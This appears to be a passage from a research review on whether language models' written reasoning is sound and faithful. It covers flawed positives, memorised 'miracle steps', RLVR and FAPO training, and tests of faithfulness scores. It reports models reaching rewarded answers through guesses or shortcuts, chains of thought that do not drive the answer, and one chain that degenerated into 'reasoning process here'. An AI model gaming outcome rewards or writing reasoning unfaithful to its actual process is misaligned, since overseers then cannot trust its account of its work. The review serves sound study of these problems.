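Miracle steps are the most puzzling kind of flaw, because the written reasoning doesn't explain where the correct answer came from. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. On problems where the model had written a miracle step, the 64 answers included the correct one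 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other kinds of flaw. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised answers during its original training, although they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Having the correct answer among 64 candidates is also much weaker evidence than giving it outright. Still, the model could often narrow down the answer from the question alone, and a correct answer reached that way earns the same outcome reward as one the model derived.

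Larger models also produced flawed positives. The researchers picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Among the correct answers to these questions, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary questions, since the questions were selected because they had produced flawed positives in the small model. All four models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

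The format of the question also matters. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) read correct answers from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome reward, 20 from each of three tests. They found flawed reasoning in 4 answers from AIME 2024, 1 from AIME 2025, and 10 from GPQA, which is multiple-choice. The samples are small, but one would expect this difference if guessing is easier with a list of options.

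Larger studies rely on model judges, which vary in strictness. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, Ding and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of correct answers from three other models. A smaller judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, caught 98% of the correct answers with flawed reasoning in a benchmark, but 31% of the solutions it flagged were sound. Some judges flagged solutions for trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. No single rate therefore applies to models in general, but all these studies found flawed reasoning behind too many correct answers to ignore.

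### Does training on answers make reasoning sounder?

Reinforcement learning on answers, or RLVR, raises the share of questions that a model gets right on the first attempt, but the same model without RLVR often catches up when both get many attempts. Researchers measure this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already write.

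Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that many of the untrained model's successes are flawed positives. Their measure counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) ÷ C(G, K)

Here G is the number of responses sampled, D is the number with correct reasoning and a correct answer, and C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose that 4 of 10 responses have the right answer, but only 1 of those 4 also has correct reasoning. If 5 of the 10 are chosen at random, they will include a right answer 98% of the time and the response with correct reasoning 50% of the time.

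The researchers compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR, using an 8-billion-parameter judge that read each chain of thought several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model had a higher CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024, even though the untrained model caught up on ordinary Pass@K. The judge sometimes approves flawed reasoning, and at K = 1,024 a single such mistake can count as a success. This should help the model that more often reaches correct answers through flawed reasoning, so judging errors probably made the trained model's lead look smaller than it was. The lead was less clear on two easier sets of problems. It disappeared on Minerva, which includes many physics questions, whereas the training problems were all math problems with whole-number answers.

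Wen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, GRPO favours sound reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β, and that a share p of the model's responses is sound. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of the responses are sound, α is 0.95 and β is 0.2, these are 0.76 and −0.76. If β is 0.9, they shrink to 0.09 and −0.09, so GRPO, like STaR's filter, does little against a shortcut that usually works.

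The theorem is about averages, so some kinds of unsound reasoning can still become more common. In the first case, suppose most of the unsound responses are guesses but a few use a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. The shortcut's average advantage is 0.66, so GRPO will reinforce it even as unsound reasoning as a whole declines. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce a model's existing biases when these happen to produce right answers.

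Flawed positives disappeared slowly in their own training run. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onwards. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate during RLVR, but flawed positives stayed at about 30% of its correct answers.

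### Does the model use the reasoning it writes?

A chain of thought can be sound without having any effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, therefore measured two other properties. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), depends on how much the answer changes when the model has to answer early:

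CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the chain, pₖ is the probability the model gives to its final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is that probability after the whole chain. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. If the probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of the chain and 0.9 throughout the second, the divergence from p_T is 0.37 (using natural logarithms) in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token onwards, CIR is 0.

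CIR can separate A from D in the pens example. D's model has £8 in the note and can give that answer a high probability before it writes anything, whereas A's model may need to do the sum first. But a model that can work out the cost without writing down any steps would also score near 0, as would one that found the answer in its first line and checked it over the next twenty. A low CIR therefore shows that most of the text made little difference to the answer, but the text may still be true.

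The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain is complete enough for someone else to follow. A program deletes the final answer from the chain. Another model, the verifier, then follows the remaining steps to an answer, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 otherwise

A should pass, because a verifier that hasn't seen the question can still get £8 from "4 × £2". C gives the verifier nothing to work from. B would probably pass too, since the verifier can work out 12 − 4 = 8 without the question, so SR doesn't detect unsound reasoning either. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive and consider a low score more informative than a high one.

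They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, with RLVR on each of 40 tasks, many of them puzzles such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. In one extreme case, after another small model was trained on a number puzzle, its chain of thought consisted only of the words "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

To see whether the models needed the reasoning, the researchers repeated the training with models that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models did about 5 percentage points better on average than the models that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first did 18 points better. Low scores on both measures therefore seem to identify tasks where the written reasoning did not improve accuracy.

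This result fits Wen and colleagues' theorem better than it first appears to, because the theorem assumes that sound reasoning is more likely to lead to the right answer. If a model can answer just as well without reasoning, α and β are nearly equal and the reward favors sound chains almost no more than unsound ones. Yu and colleagues also saw improvement on difficult mathematics, where the steps matter. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 tasks, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

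Model size may explain some of the remaining difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally improved for a 7-billion-parameter model. Some conflict remains, though, because Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and a chain too vague for a verifier to follow would presumably fail their test too.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to restore the scores. On eight tasks where both were close to 0, they first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini. With 64 examples, CIR ended RLVR at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without any. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% in the runs with more examples. The other remedy needs no examples, and adds one of the measures to the reward:

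reward = outcome reward + SR, or outcome reward + CIR

Training on either measure generally raised both. A model might raise SR just by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also computed a stricter version that deletes such repetitions, and it rose too. More of the chains contained concrete steps and calculations. Accuracy generally stayed about the same, so better reasoning did not bring better answers in this case.

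### Do models learn more from sound reasoning?

Mang and colleagues trained a model to reason soundly by replacing the outcome reward with a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for the problem. It gives points for specific actions, such as stating why a step is valid, and has to allow for any correct method.
2. Gemini scores a range of solutions against the rubric.
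3. A 4-billion-parameter model, the rubric reward model, learns to predict those scores.
4. The policy trains on the predicted score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Among correct answers, 98% of those the rubric reward model scored 0 had flawed reasoning, compared with 18% of those it scored 10. Its F1 score for detecting these flawed positives was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for an existing process reward model. F1 combines the share of flawed positives that a model finds with the share of the answers it flagged that were in fact flawed.

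The table compares two policies trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model, each with 1,024 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem.

| Reward | At least one correct answer | At least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

These figures measure whether the model can find a sound solution at all, not how often it writes one. The mix of flaws also changed. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because longer solutions leave more room for small mistakes.

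Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions, so the rubric-trained model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly. But Gemini's verdicts agreed well with those of human experts (an F1 score of 0.90) and showed no bias towards that model, which also did better when only the answers counted. A harder objection is that rubrics, unlike outcome rewards, contain information about how to solve each problem, so the gain may have come from this extra help rather than from penalising flawed positives. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the rubrics' contribution from that of the strong model that wrote them.

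FAPO, from Ding and colleagues, keeps the outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but subtracts a penalty λ for flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A small judge model detects them. While the judge was being trained, it lost reward in proportion to the distance between the step it marked as wrong and the first faulty step, so it could not earn full reward just by predicting that a solution contained an error.

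With λ at 1, the default, a flawed positive earns 0. In the earlier group of four responses about the pens, A now gets 1, B and C get 0, and "12 × £2 = £24" gets −1. The advantages are 1.41 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1.41 for the wrong answer, whereas plain GRPO gave A, B and C 0.58 each. If wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, the group's mean falls below 0 and flawed positives have a positive advantage. If sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, flawed positives have a negative one. In general, the switch comes when

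sound solutions ÷ wrong answers = 2/λ − 1

The design reflects what Ding and colleagues found when they treated flawed positives as wrong answers from the start. Compared with the plain outcome reward, the model learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate. Flawed positives were most common on problems a model rarely solved, where they may be the only correct answers to learn from.

The table gives results for 32-billion-parameter models, with Qwen3-32B judging the reasoning.

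| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward (%) | Accuracy, FAPO (%) | Flawed share of correct answers, outcome reward (%) | Flawed share, FAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| GPQA | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 42.0 |

The researchers read 20 correct answers per test themselves and found flawed reasoning in 2, 0 and 7 of them, compared with 4, 1 and 10 for the model trained on outcomes alone.

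The evidence that flawed positives help early in training is more about speed than the final result. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the default penalty gave a score of 36.8, against 32.1 with no penalty. Penalizing flawed positives sooner, when there were only half as many sound solutions as wrong answers, gave 39.6, and an even earlier switch might have done better. (The λ values the paper lists for some of these runs contradict its formula and seem to be the resulting rewards instead.)

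### Learning from wrong answers

Model-written solutions can be useful training material even when their answers are wrong. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned small models on three kinds of solution: correct ones written by people, model-written ones with correct answers and model-written ones with wrong answers. On MATH, a 2-billion-parameter model learned more from both kinds of model-written solution than from the human ones. Its best accuracy was 17% with human solutions and 23% with model-written ones.

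The researchers suggest two reasons. The first is that model-written text is closer to what the student would write anyway, so it is easier to learn from. Rewording the human solutions with a language model also improved results. The second is that a solution with a wrong answer may contain mostly good steps. For example, "12 pens are 5 groups of three; 5 × £2 = £10" gives the wrong price, but it would probably teach a student more about proportions than B does.

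Correct answers still mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Three student models solved 34% to 38% of the puzzles after training on solutions with correct answers, but only 16% to 21% after training on solutions with wrong ones. The untrained models solved almost none, so even training on wrong solutions improved them.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, report a similar result from a method for shortening a model's reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model either on 1,000 of its own solutions or on only the 421 with correct answers. Training on the full set gave higher accuracy on two competitions, 50.0% against 43.3% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% against 33.3% on HMMT 2025. Each competition has 30 problems, so these are differences of two and six problems. The full set was also more than twice as large, and filtering had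 removed many long solutions to hard problems, so either could explain the gap. On AIME 2025, both versions did much worse than the original model, which scored 73.3%.

Comparisons of filters are no more decisive. Zhang and colleagues, who found a small gain on their benchmark from keeping only solutions with correct answers, also tried two other filters on the teacher's reasoning. The table gives the student's average accuracy on seven text benchmarks and its success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites.

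| Solutions kept | Text benchmarks (%) | WebArena (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.8 | 22.8 |
| Those with a correct answer from the teacher | 44.7 | 14.7 |
| Those for questions that the student gets wrong | 43.9 | 27.6 |
| Those that a judge rates highly | 41.0 | 15.6 |

The judge's filter appears to do worst on text, which weakens the case for scoring the reasoning as a whole. But the judge for those tasks was Llama-2-70B, an old model, while Zhang and colleagues report good agreement with human experts for GPT-4o. The filters also differ in which questions they keep and how many. On WebArena, the student did best when its training concentrated on questions it couldn't yet answer, regardless of the quality of the solutions.

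### What would settle the question

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a wrong answer doesn't always mean the reasoning was unsound. *Shape of Thought* and *Hint Tuning* varied whether the answer was correct, while the rubric reward and FAPO varied the reward for flawed reasoning. It is consistent to find that a nearly sound solution is worth learning from despite its wrong answer, and that a correct answer should earn less when the reasoning is bad. Both findings are reasons not to score the answer alone.

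The training methods also differ. In fine-tuning, a student model can learn new steps from a stronger teacher's solution even if the final step is wrong. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from its own attempts, and the reward determines which behaviors become more common. A flaw that does little harm in a teacher's solutions could matter more when training rewards it thousands of times.

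Differing definitions of soundness explain another part of the disagreement, particularly over how often models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Nobody has shown that learning to divide by x without checking that x is nonzero harms a model's performance in the way that learning to guess might. Whether a model uses its written reasoning seems to depend mostly on the task and the model's size, since a small model that can solve a puzzle without written steps gains nothing by writing good ones.

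What none of these studies did was to vary soundness while holding everything else constant. A better experiment would take one teacher and one set of problems, and have mathematicians sort the teacher's solutions into four groups:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good method | Sound throughout | One slip, such as 5 groups of three |
| Bad method | Flawed positive, such as B | Wrong throughout |

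The groups would need the same problems, the same number of solutions and similar lengths, with harmless flaws separated from serious ones. Student models of several sizes would each train on one group. They would then be tested on new problems where the common shortcuts fail, such as the price of 15 pens. Graders would mark both the reasoning and the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If students learned as much from flawed positives as from sound solutions, checking the answer would be a good enough filter. If they learned more from solutions with one slip than from flawed positives, developers should give the steps more weight than the answer.

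Reinforcement learning needs a separate test, because a penalty on flawed positives also reduces the total reward for correct answers, and that might help by itself. The test would train one policy with a penalty on flawed positives and another with the same penalty on an equal number of randomly chosen correct answers. If the first policy did no better than the second, FAPO's gains would have little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

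## Do the automatic scores measure what they are said to measure?

Researchers can test a score by applying it to explanations they already know to be good or bad, or by comparing it with human judgments. Both methods need a trustworthy standard, and it is unclear whether one exists for faithfulness.

### FRAME: three requirements for a score

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested scores that measure how much a rationale improves a simulator's predictions of a model's answers. They set three requirements:

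1. The model's answer, used as its own rationale, should get the highest score, because nothing could predict the answer better.
2. Rewording this rationale should hardly change the score, but changing its meaning should change it a lot.
3. The score of this rationale should not depend on how accurate the model is, because an answer gives itself away whether it is right or wrong.

The researchers compared four simulators. Three were pretrained, meaning they had already learned from a large collection of text. The table gives results on e-SNLI, in percentage points.

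| Simulator | Score of the answer as a rationale | Change after rewording | Change after altering the meaning | Gap between the model's right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | −7.3 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Pretrained, taught the correct answers | −1.7 | 6.1 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| Pretrained, taught the model's answers | 9.1 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 33.0 |
| Not pretrained, taught the model's answers | 54.8 | 0.1 | 40.8 | 1.9 |

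None of the pretrained simulators met all three requirements. A model used as its own simulator predicts its answers perfectly without a rationale, so its score can never rise above zero. Rewording a rationale also changed that score almost as much as altering its meaning. The third simulator, which resembles the one in LAS, gained only 9.1 points from being told the answer, probably because it could already predict most answers. This may also explain its 33-point gap. A simulator that knows the task will tend to predict the correct answer, so a rationale can help it more when the model was wrong.

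Chan and colleagues therefore recommend a simulator without pretraining, which did best overall on the first and third requirements. On the second, it did best on e-SNLI but not on CoS-E, where altering the meaning changed its score by about 26 points, compared with over 80 for the pretrained simulator taught the correct answers.

They also tried the idea on people. Because people cannot forget what they know, five participants read 50 common-sense questions in a cipher that moved each letter one place along the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Seeing the model's answer improved their predictions by 71.6 points when the questions were in cipher, compared with 51.6 points when they were in ordinary English.

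Removing the simulator's knowledge gives the rationale more room to help, but also removes what a reader needs to follow an argument. A simulator that knows no arithmetic can learn that certain words go with certain answers, but it can't work out £8 from "4 groups of three". The normalised gain from the fifth view is a gentler correction, because it adjusts for how little a knowledgeable simulator can improve.

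The first requirement is harder to defend. It makes "£8" the ideal explanation of why 12 pens cost £8, although researchers who hold the fourth view designed their scores to penalise this kind of leakage. RORA is designed to give a bare statement of the answer a low score, so it would fail the requirement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the answer reveals very little about the model's reasoning and advise researchers to look beyond scores of this type. Their first test can show whether a score responds to a link between rationale and answer, but not whether it distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.

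### Human explanations that score badly

Human explanations might seem a better standard. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, examined explanations in which people had highlighted words of the input instead of writing sentences. Two common scores for highlights depend on how the model reacts when it sees only part of the text:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlighted words only))

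comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave for the full text. Suppose p is 0.9 for the full text, 0.7 for the highlighted words alone and 0.3 for the remaining words. Sufficiency is then 0.8 and comprehensiveness is 0.6. A good highlight should score highly on both.

Human highlights often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models tested, their comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5 across six datasets. On five of the six, their sufficiency was lower with RoBERTa than with much simpler models, so the same highlights can score worse with a more accurate model.

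Some low scores came from mistakes by the people who highlighted the words. One person highlighted only one of two insults in a comment, and comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other insult was enough for the model to classify the comment as an attack. Other low scores came from errors by the model. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the next. Those two words are enough to show a person the contradiction, but their sufficiency was 0.002.

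A third problem comes from the score itself. For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one", the correct highlight is no words at all, since there is no attack to mark. Its sufficiency was 0.971, because the model also classifies an empty text as harmless. Carton and colleagues correct for this by using the empty text as a baseline:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of no words) ÷ (1 − sufficiency of no words)

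If no words score 0.6 and the highlighted words score 0.8, the normalised value is 0.5. For the harmless comment it is 0.

Models may also do badly on highlighted words because they were trained only on complete sentences. On e-SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell when its input was the highlighted words alone. When it was also trained on highlighted words, its accuracy on them rose above the level for full text. Some of this improvement may be leakage, because the amount of highlighted text could reveal the label. People highlighted nearly 40% of the words when the first sentence implied the second but only 16% when the sentences were unrelated.

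Even after the corrections, these results don't prove that the scores are wrong. People highlight the words that would lead them to a label, and a model may have used other words. So we know that human highlights are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model. Carton and colleagues advise against treating them as a gold standard.

### Simulators that already know the task

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models acted as simulators, predicting how small classifiers would label texts such as film reviews and biographies. Every simulator received a description of the task and the class names. In some conditions, it also received 20 example texts with the classifier's labels, explanations of the classifier, or both. It then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts, which came without explanations. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier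 mislabeled half of them, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5.

With no examples and no explanations, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. If half of the classifier's labels are correct, a simulator that matches all of those must also match 40% of the incorrect ones to score 0.7, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The simulators and classifiers probably confused the same similar classes.

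Explanations did little to improve the simulators' scores. The most helpful kind, a list of words for the concepts that a classifier uses internally, generally raised scores by one to three points for three of the four simulators. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation. Free-text rationales did not reliably improve any simulator's scores.

Other results also suggest that the simulators were solving the task themselves. Their predictions in any two conditions matched 77% to 90% of the time. On film reviews, simulators without examples gave the correct label over 90% of the time, but simulators matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews. Instructing them to reproduce the classifier's label even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

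The simulators also did equally well with explanations of very different quality. For a classifier that sorts biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept in favour of "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another method's main concept for dentists consisted of words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", marked as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 0.712 on these biographies. The second description may be true of the classifier. Each average also covers explanations of all three classes, so the tie doesn't show that these two descriptions are equally useful. But this score wouldn't help a developer choose between the two methods.

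The researchers suggest that the explanations may contain little information that the simulators lack, or that the simulators may ignore useful information because solving the task directly is easier. The experiments can't rule out either interpretation. Explanations helped most on a dataset with similar classes, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did worse without help. This fits both interpretations, since a simulator that can't solve a task has more to gain from an explanation and is more likely to use it.

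### Hiding the names of the classes

One remedy is to replace class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 1". A simulator without examples or explanations should then do no better than chance. To test this, the researchers added an explanation that only names the class, for example by associating Class 1 with the concept "surgeon".

This explanation's average score was 2.2 points higher than that of the best genuine method and 13.8 points higher than the score with no explanation. When the class names were visible, it had made almost no difference (0.2 points). It lets the simulator translate the labels and go back to solving the task, without describing anything about how the classifier works. Deleting class names from the explanations would not fully prevent this, because words such as "operating theatre" also identify a surgeon.

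The paper makes five recommendations:

- Include more texts that the classifier gets wrong, since these separate its behaviour from the correct answer.
- Compare every method with an explanation that only names the class.
- Use several simulators, report their results separately and prefer the more capable ones.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
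- Choose new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from what they already know.

The third recommendation depends on the last one because a more capable simulator may make better use of an explanation but can also solve more tasks without one. The simulators in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

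The results also affect how to read normalised gain, since an explanation can raise it just by helping the simulator solve the task.

### Do tests of faithfulness agree with human labels?

Other tests of faithfulness need no simulator. They alter a model's chain of thought and check whether its answer changes. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of several such tests with human labels for 1,183 chains of thought from four models.

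Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful by reading it. They looked for two warning signs. One was post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps seem to justify an answer the model had already chosen, for instance by discussing only the option it picked. The other was a spurious chain, in which the steps don't connect, often because an essential one is missing. The experts labelled the chains separately, discussed their disagreements, checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. They labelled 389 chains unfaithful, including 185 with correct answers.

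Shen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Suppose the experts and a test each label 30 of 100 chains unfaithful, and their labels match on 70. By chance, both would label a chain unfaithful 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and faithful 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree 58% of the time. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.29.

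Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. On algebra problems answered by GPT-4o-mini, one test matched the experts on 89% of chains, but its kappa was −0.05, slightly below the 0 expected by chance.

The experts' final agreement with each other ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the question sets. These values are high partly because the experts had already discussed their disagreements and removed the unresolved cases.

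Each test below alters steps in a chain. If the model keeps its answer, the chain counts as unfaithful, because the altered steps are assumed not to have determined the answer. The table covers 16 combinations of four models and four question sets, and the averages were calculated from the paper's figures.

| Test | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert mistakes into the chain | −0.15 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
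| Paraphrase steps | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Remove steps | −0.16 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Cut the chain short and demand an answer | −0.15 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Guess at random | −0.21 | 0.07 | −0.06 |

Agreement with the experts was therefore weak on average. The random guesses should have scored about 0, so their range shows that any single value could be off by 0.1 or 0.2.

Inserting mistakes worked best on algebra, with a kappa of 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B. Shen and colleagues explain that each algebraic step usually depends on the one before, whereas in factual questions the test may alter an unimportant step. The test also can't distinguish a model that doesn't use its working from one that corrects the mistake. If a program changes A's working to "12 pens are 5 groups of three" and the model still answers £8, the test counts the chain as unfaithful in either case.

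A judge model's labels matched the experts' more closely, with kappas from 0.30 to 0.67 on logic and algebra questions. But the judge was given the same text as the experts, and its prompt contained their definitions of post-hoc and spurious reasoning. The agreement therefore shows that a model can apply these definitions much as people do, but it doesn't show that the definitions identify unfaithful chains.

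One of the paper's examples gives reason to doubt the labels. A model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to Greek and correctly concluded that the word had never stood for anything. The experts labelled the chain of thought unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion follows from the word's Greek origin, and the text doesn't show how the model chose its answer.

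So low agreement could mean that the tests are bad, the labels are bad, or both. The experts would have to give A and D from the pens example the same label, so if cutting the chain short distinguished the two, as it might, that success would count as a disagreement with the experts on this benchmark. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe a model's real reasoning directly, and use visible signs as a substitute.

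### Process scores that follow the final answer

It is easier to establish whether a step is valid, since people can check it against the problem. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such checks to test two process reward models. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote several solutions to each problem in a set of mathematics and coding problems. Programs checked the final answers, and human raters assessed the steps, aided by arithmetic checks and code execution.

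The scores from both process reward models followed the correctness of the final answer more closely than the validity of the steps. Lucky guesses scored about as high as correct answers reached by good reasoning, and solutions with good reasoning but a wrong answer scored about as low as solutions that were bad throughout.

The low scores for nearly correct solutions are partly justified, because such a solution usually contains a real error, which should lower a score based on the worst step. The high scores for lucky guesses are harder to justify, because detecting lucky guesses is a main reason for scoring steps. These high scores are also consistent with the earlier finding by Mang and colleagues that an existing process reward model was poor at detecting flawed positives.

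Wang and colleagues blame training data that depends on final answers, as continuation labels do. This may not be the whole explanation, because one of the two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, appears from its name to have been trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels. It may have learned that solutions with certain features usually turn out right, whatever the source of its labels. The experiment was a preliminary test meant to motivate the researchers' own reward, and two models are too few to show that all process reward models have this fault.

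### Comparing automatic scores with people

Scores for usefulness have a clearer standard than scores for faithfulness, because researchers can measure whether an explanation helps a reader do better. Ratings are a poor substitute for that measurement. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirenius and colleagues (2022) compared models that only wrote explanations with models that also answered the question. Explanations from the explanation-only models received higher ratings for validity, factual correctness and similarity to human explanations, but they were no more useful to a classifier that had to answer the question.

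The second kind of model invented more details, and the researchers suggest that some of these gave the classifier helpful context. Usefulness also depended on the classifier's training. Classifiers trained with human explanations relied on them and failed on the harder dataset when given model-written ones. Further training on model-written explanations taught them to separate reliable information from unreliable. An explanation may therefore score low for usefulness because the classifier wasn't trained on that kind of explanation.

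*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compares people with automatic simulators more directly. Twenty-eight participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the new version. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The table gives their accuracy on seven kinds of change, with 100 questions for each kind.

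| Change to the question | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| New question by Llama-3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| Assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| Supporting facts added | 76 | 82 |
| Word replaced by a related one | 76 | 80 |
| "Some", "most" or "all" exchanged | 82 | 84 |

The explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their overall accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The kind of question affected accuracy far more than the explanations did.

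Some explanations led people away from a correct prediction. In one case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that the model would also judge police work to be dangerous, but the comparison did not determine the model's next answer.

Explanations helped language models much more than they helped people. Average accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker simulator and 15 points for a stronger one. These averages aren't directly comparable with the human figures because they also cover explanations by two other models and a larger set of questions. The simulators could also decline to make a prediction, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation.

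On the questions that people answered, a simulator made the same prediction as a person about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations. If the simulator and the person each answered "yes" half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be only 0.2. So explanations can really improve the simulator's score, but a developer can't infer from that gain how much people would benefit. Stronger simulators might agree with people more often, but not necessarily, since they may use knowledge that people lack.

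### What better baselines can repair

Several of these failures come from crediting an explanation for something it did not contribute. Comparing the explanation with an empty highlight removes credit for the model's default answer, and comparing it with no explanation removes credit for what the simulator could already predict. An explanation that only names the class shows how far leakage alone can raise a score. Other failures require different tests rather than different baselines. Process reward models need to be tested on correct answers that people have identified as lucky guesses, and usefulness scores need to be tested on the people they are supposed to represent. Sun argues that no single measure is enough for all tasks and uses.

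Faithfulness remains a problem because there is no general record of how a model reached its answer. Suppose a set of chains all had A's wording, but half came from A's model and half from D's. A judge that read only the text couldn't tell the two halves apart, so its kappa would be 0. A better baseline wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show which model produced it.

Planted cues, like those in Counterfactual Simulation Training, offer a partial standard for checking the scores, because researchers can test whether a cue changed the answer. They could run judges and perturbation tests on chains of thought that omit a cue that changed the answer, and measure how often each method detects the omission. This would be a fairer test than using labels based on reading alone. However, it would check only one known influence per chain, and an explanation that mentions the cue could still misdescribe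 everything else that led to the answer.

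## Do the scores stay meaningful when models are trained to raise them?

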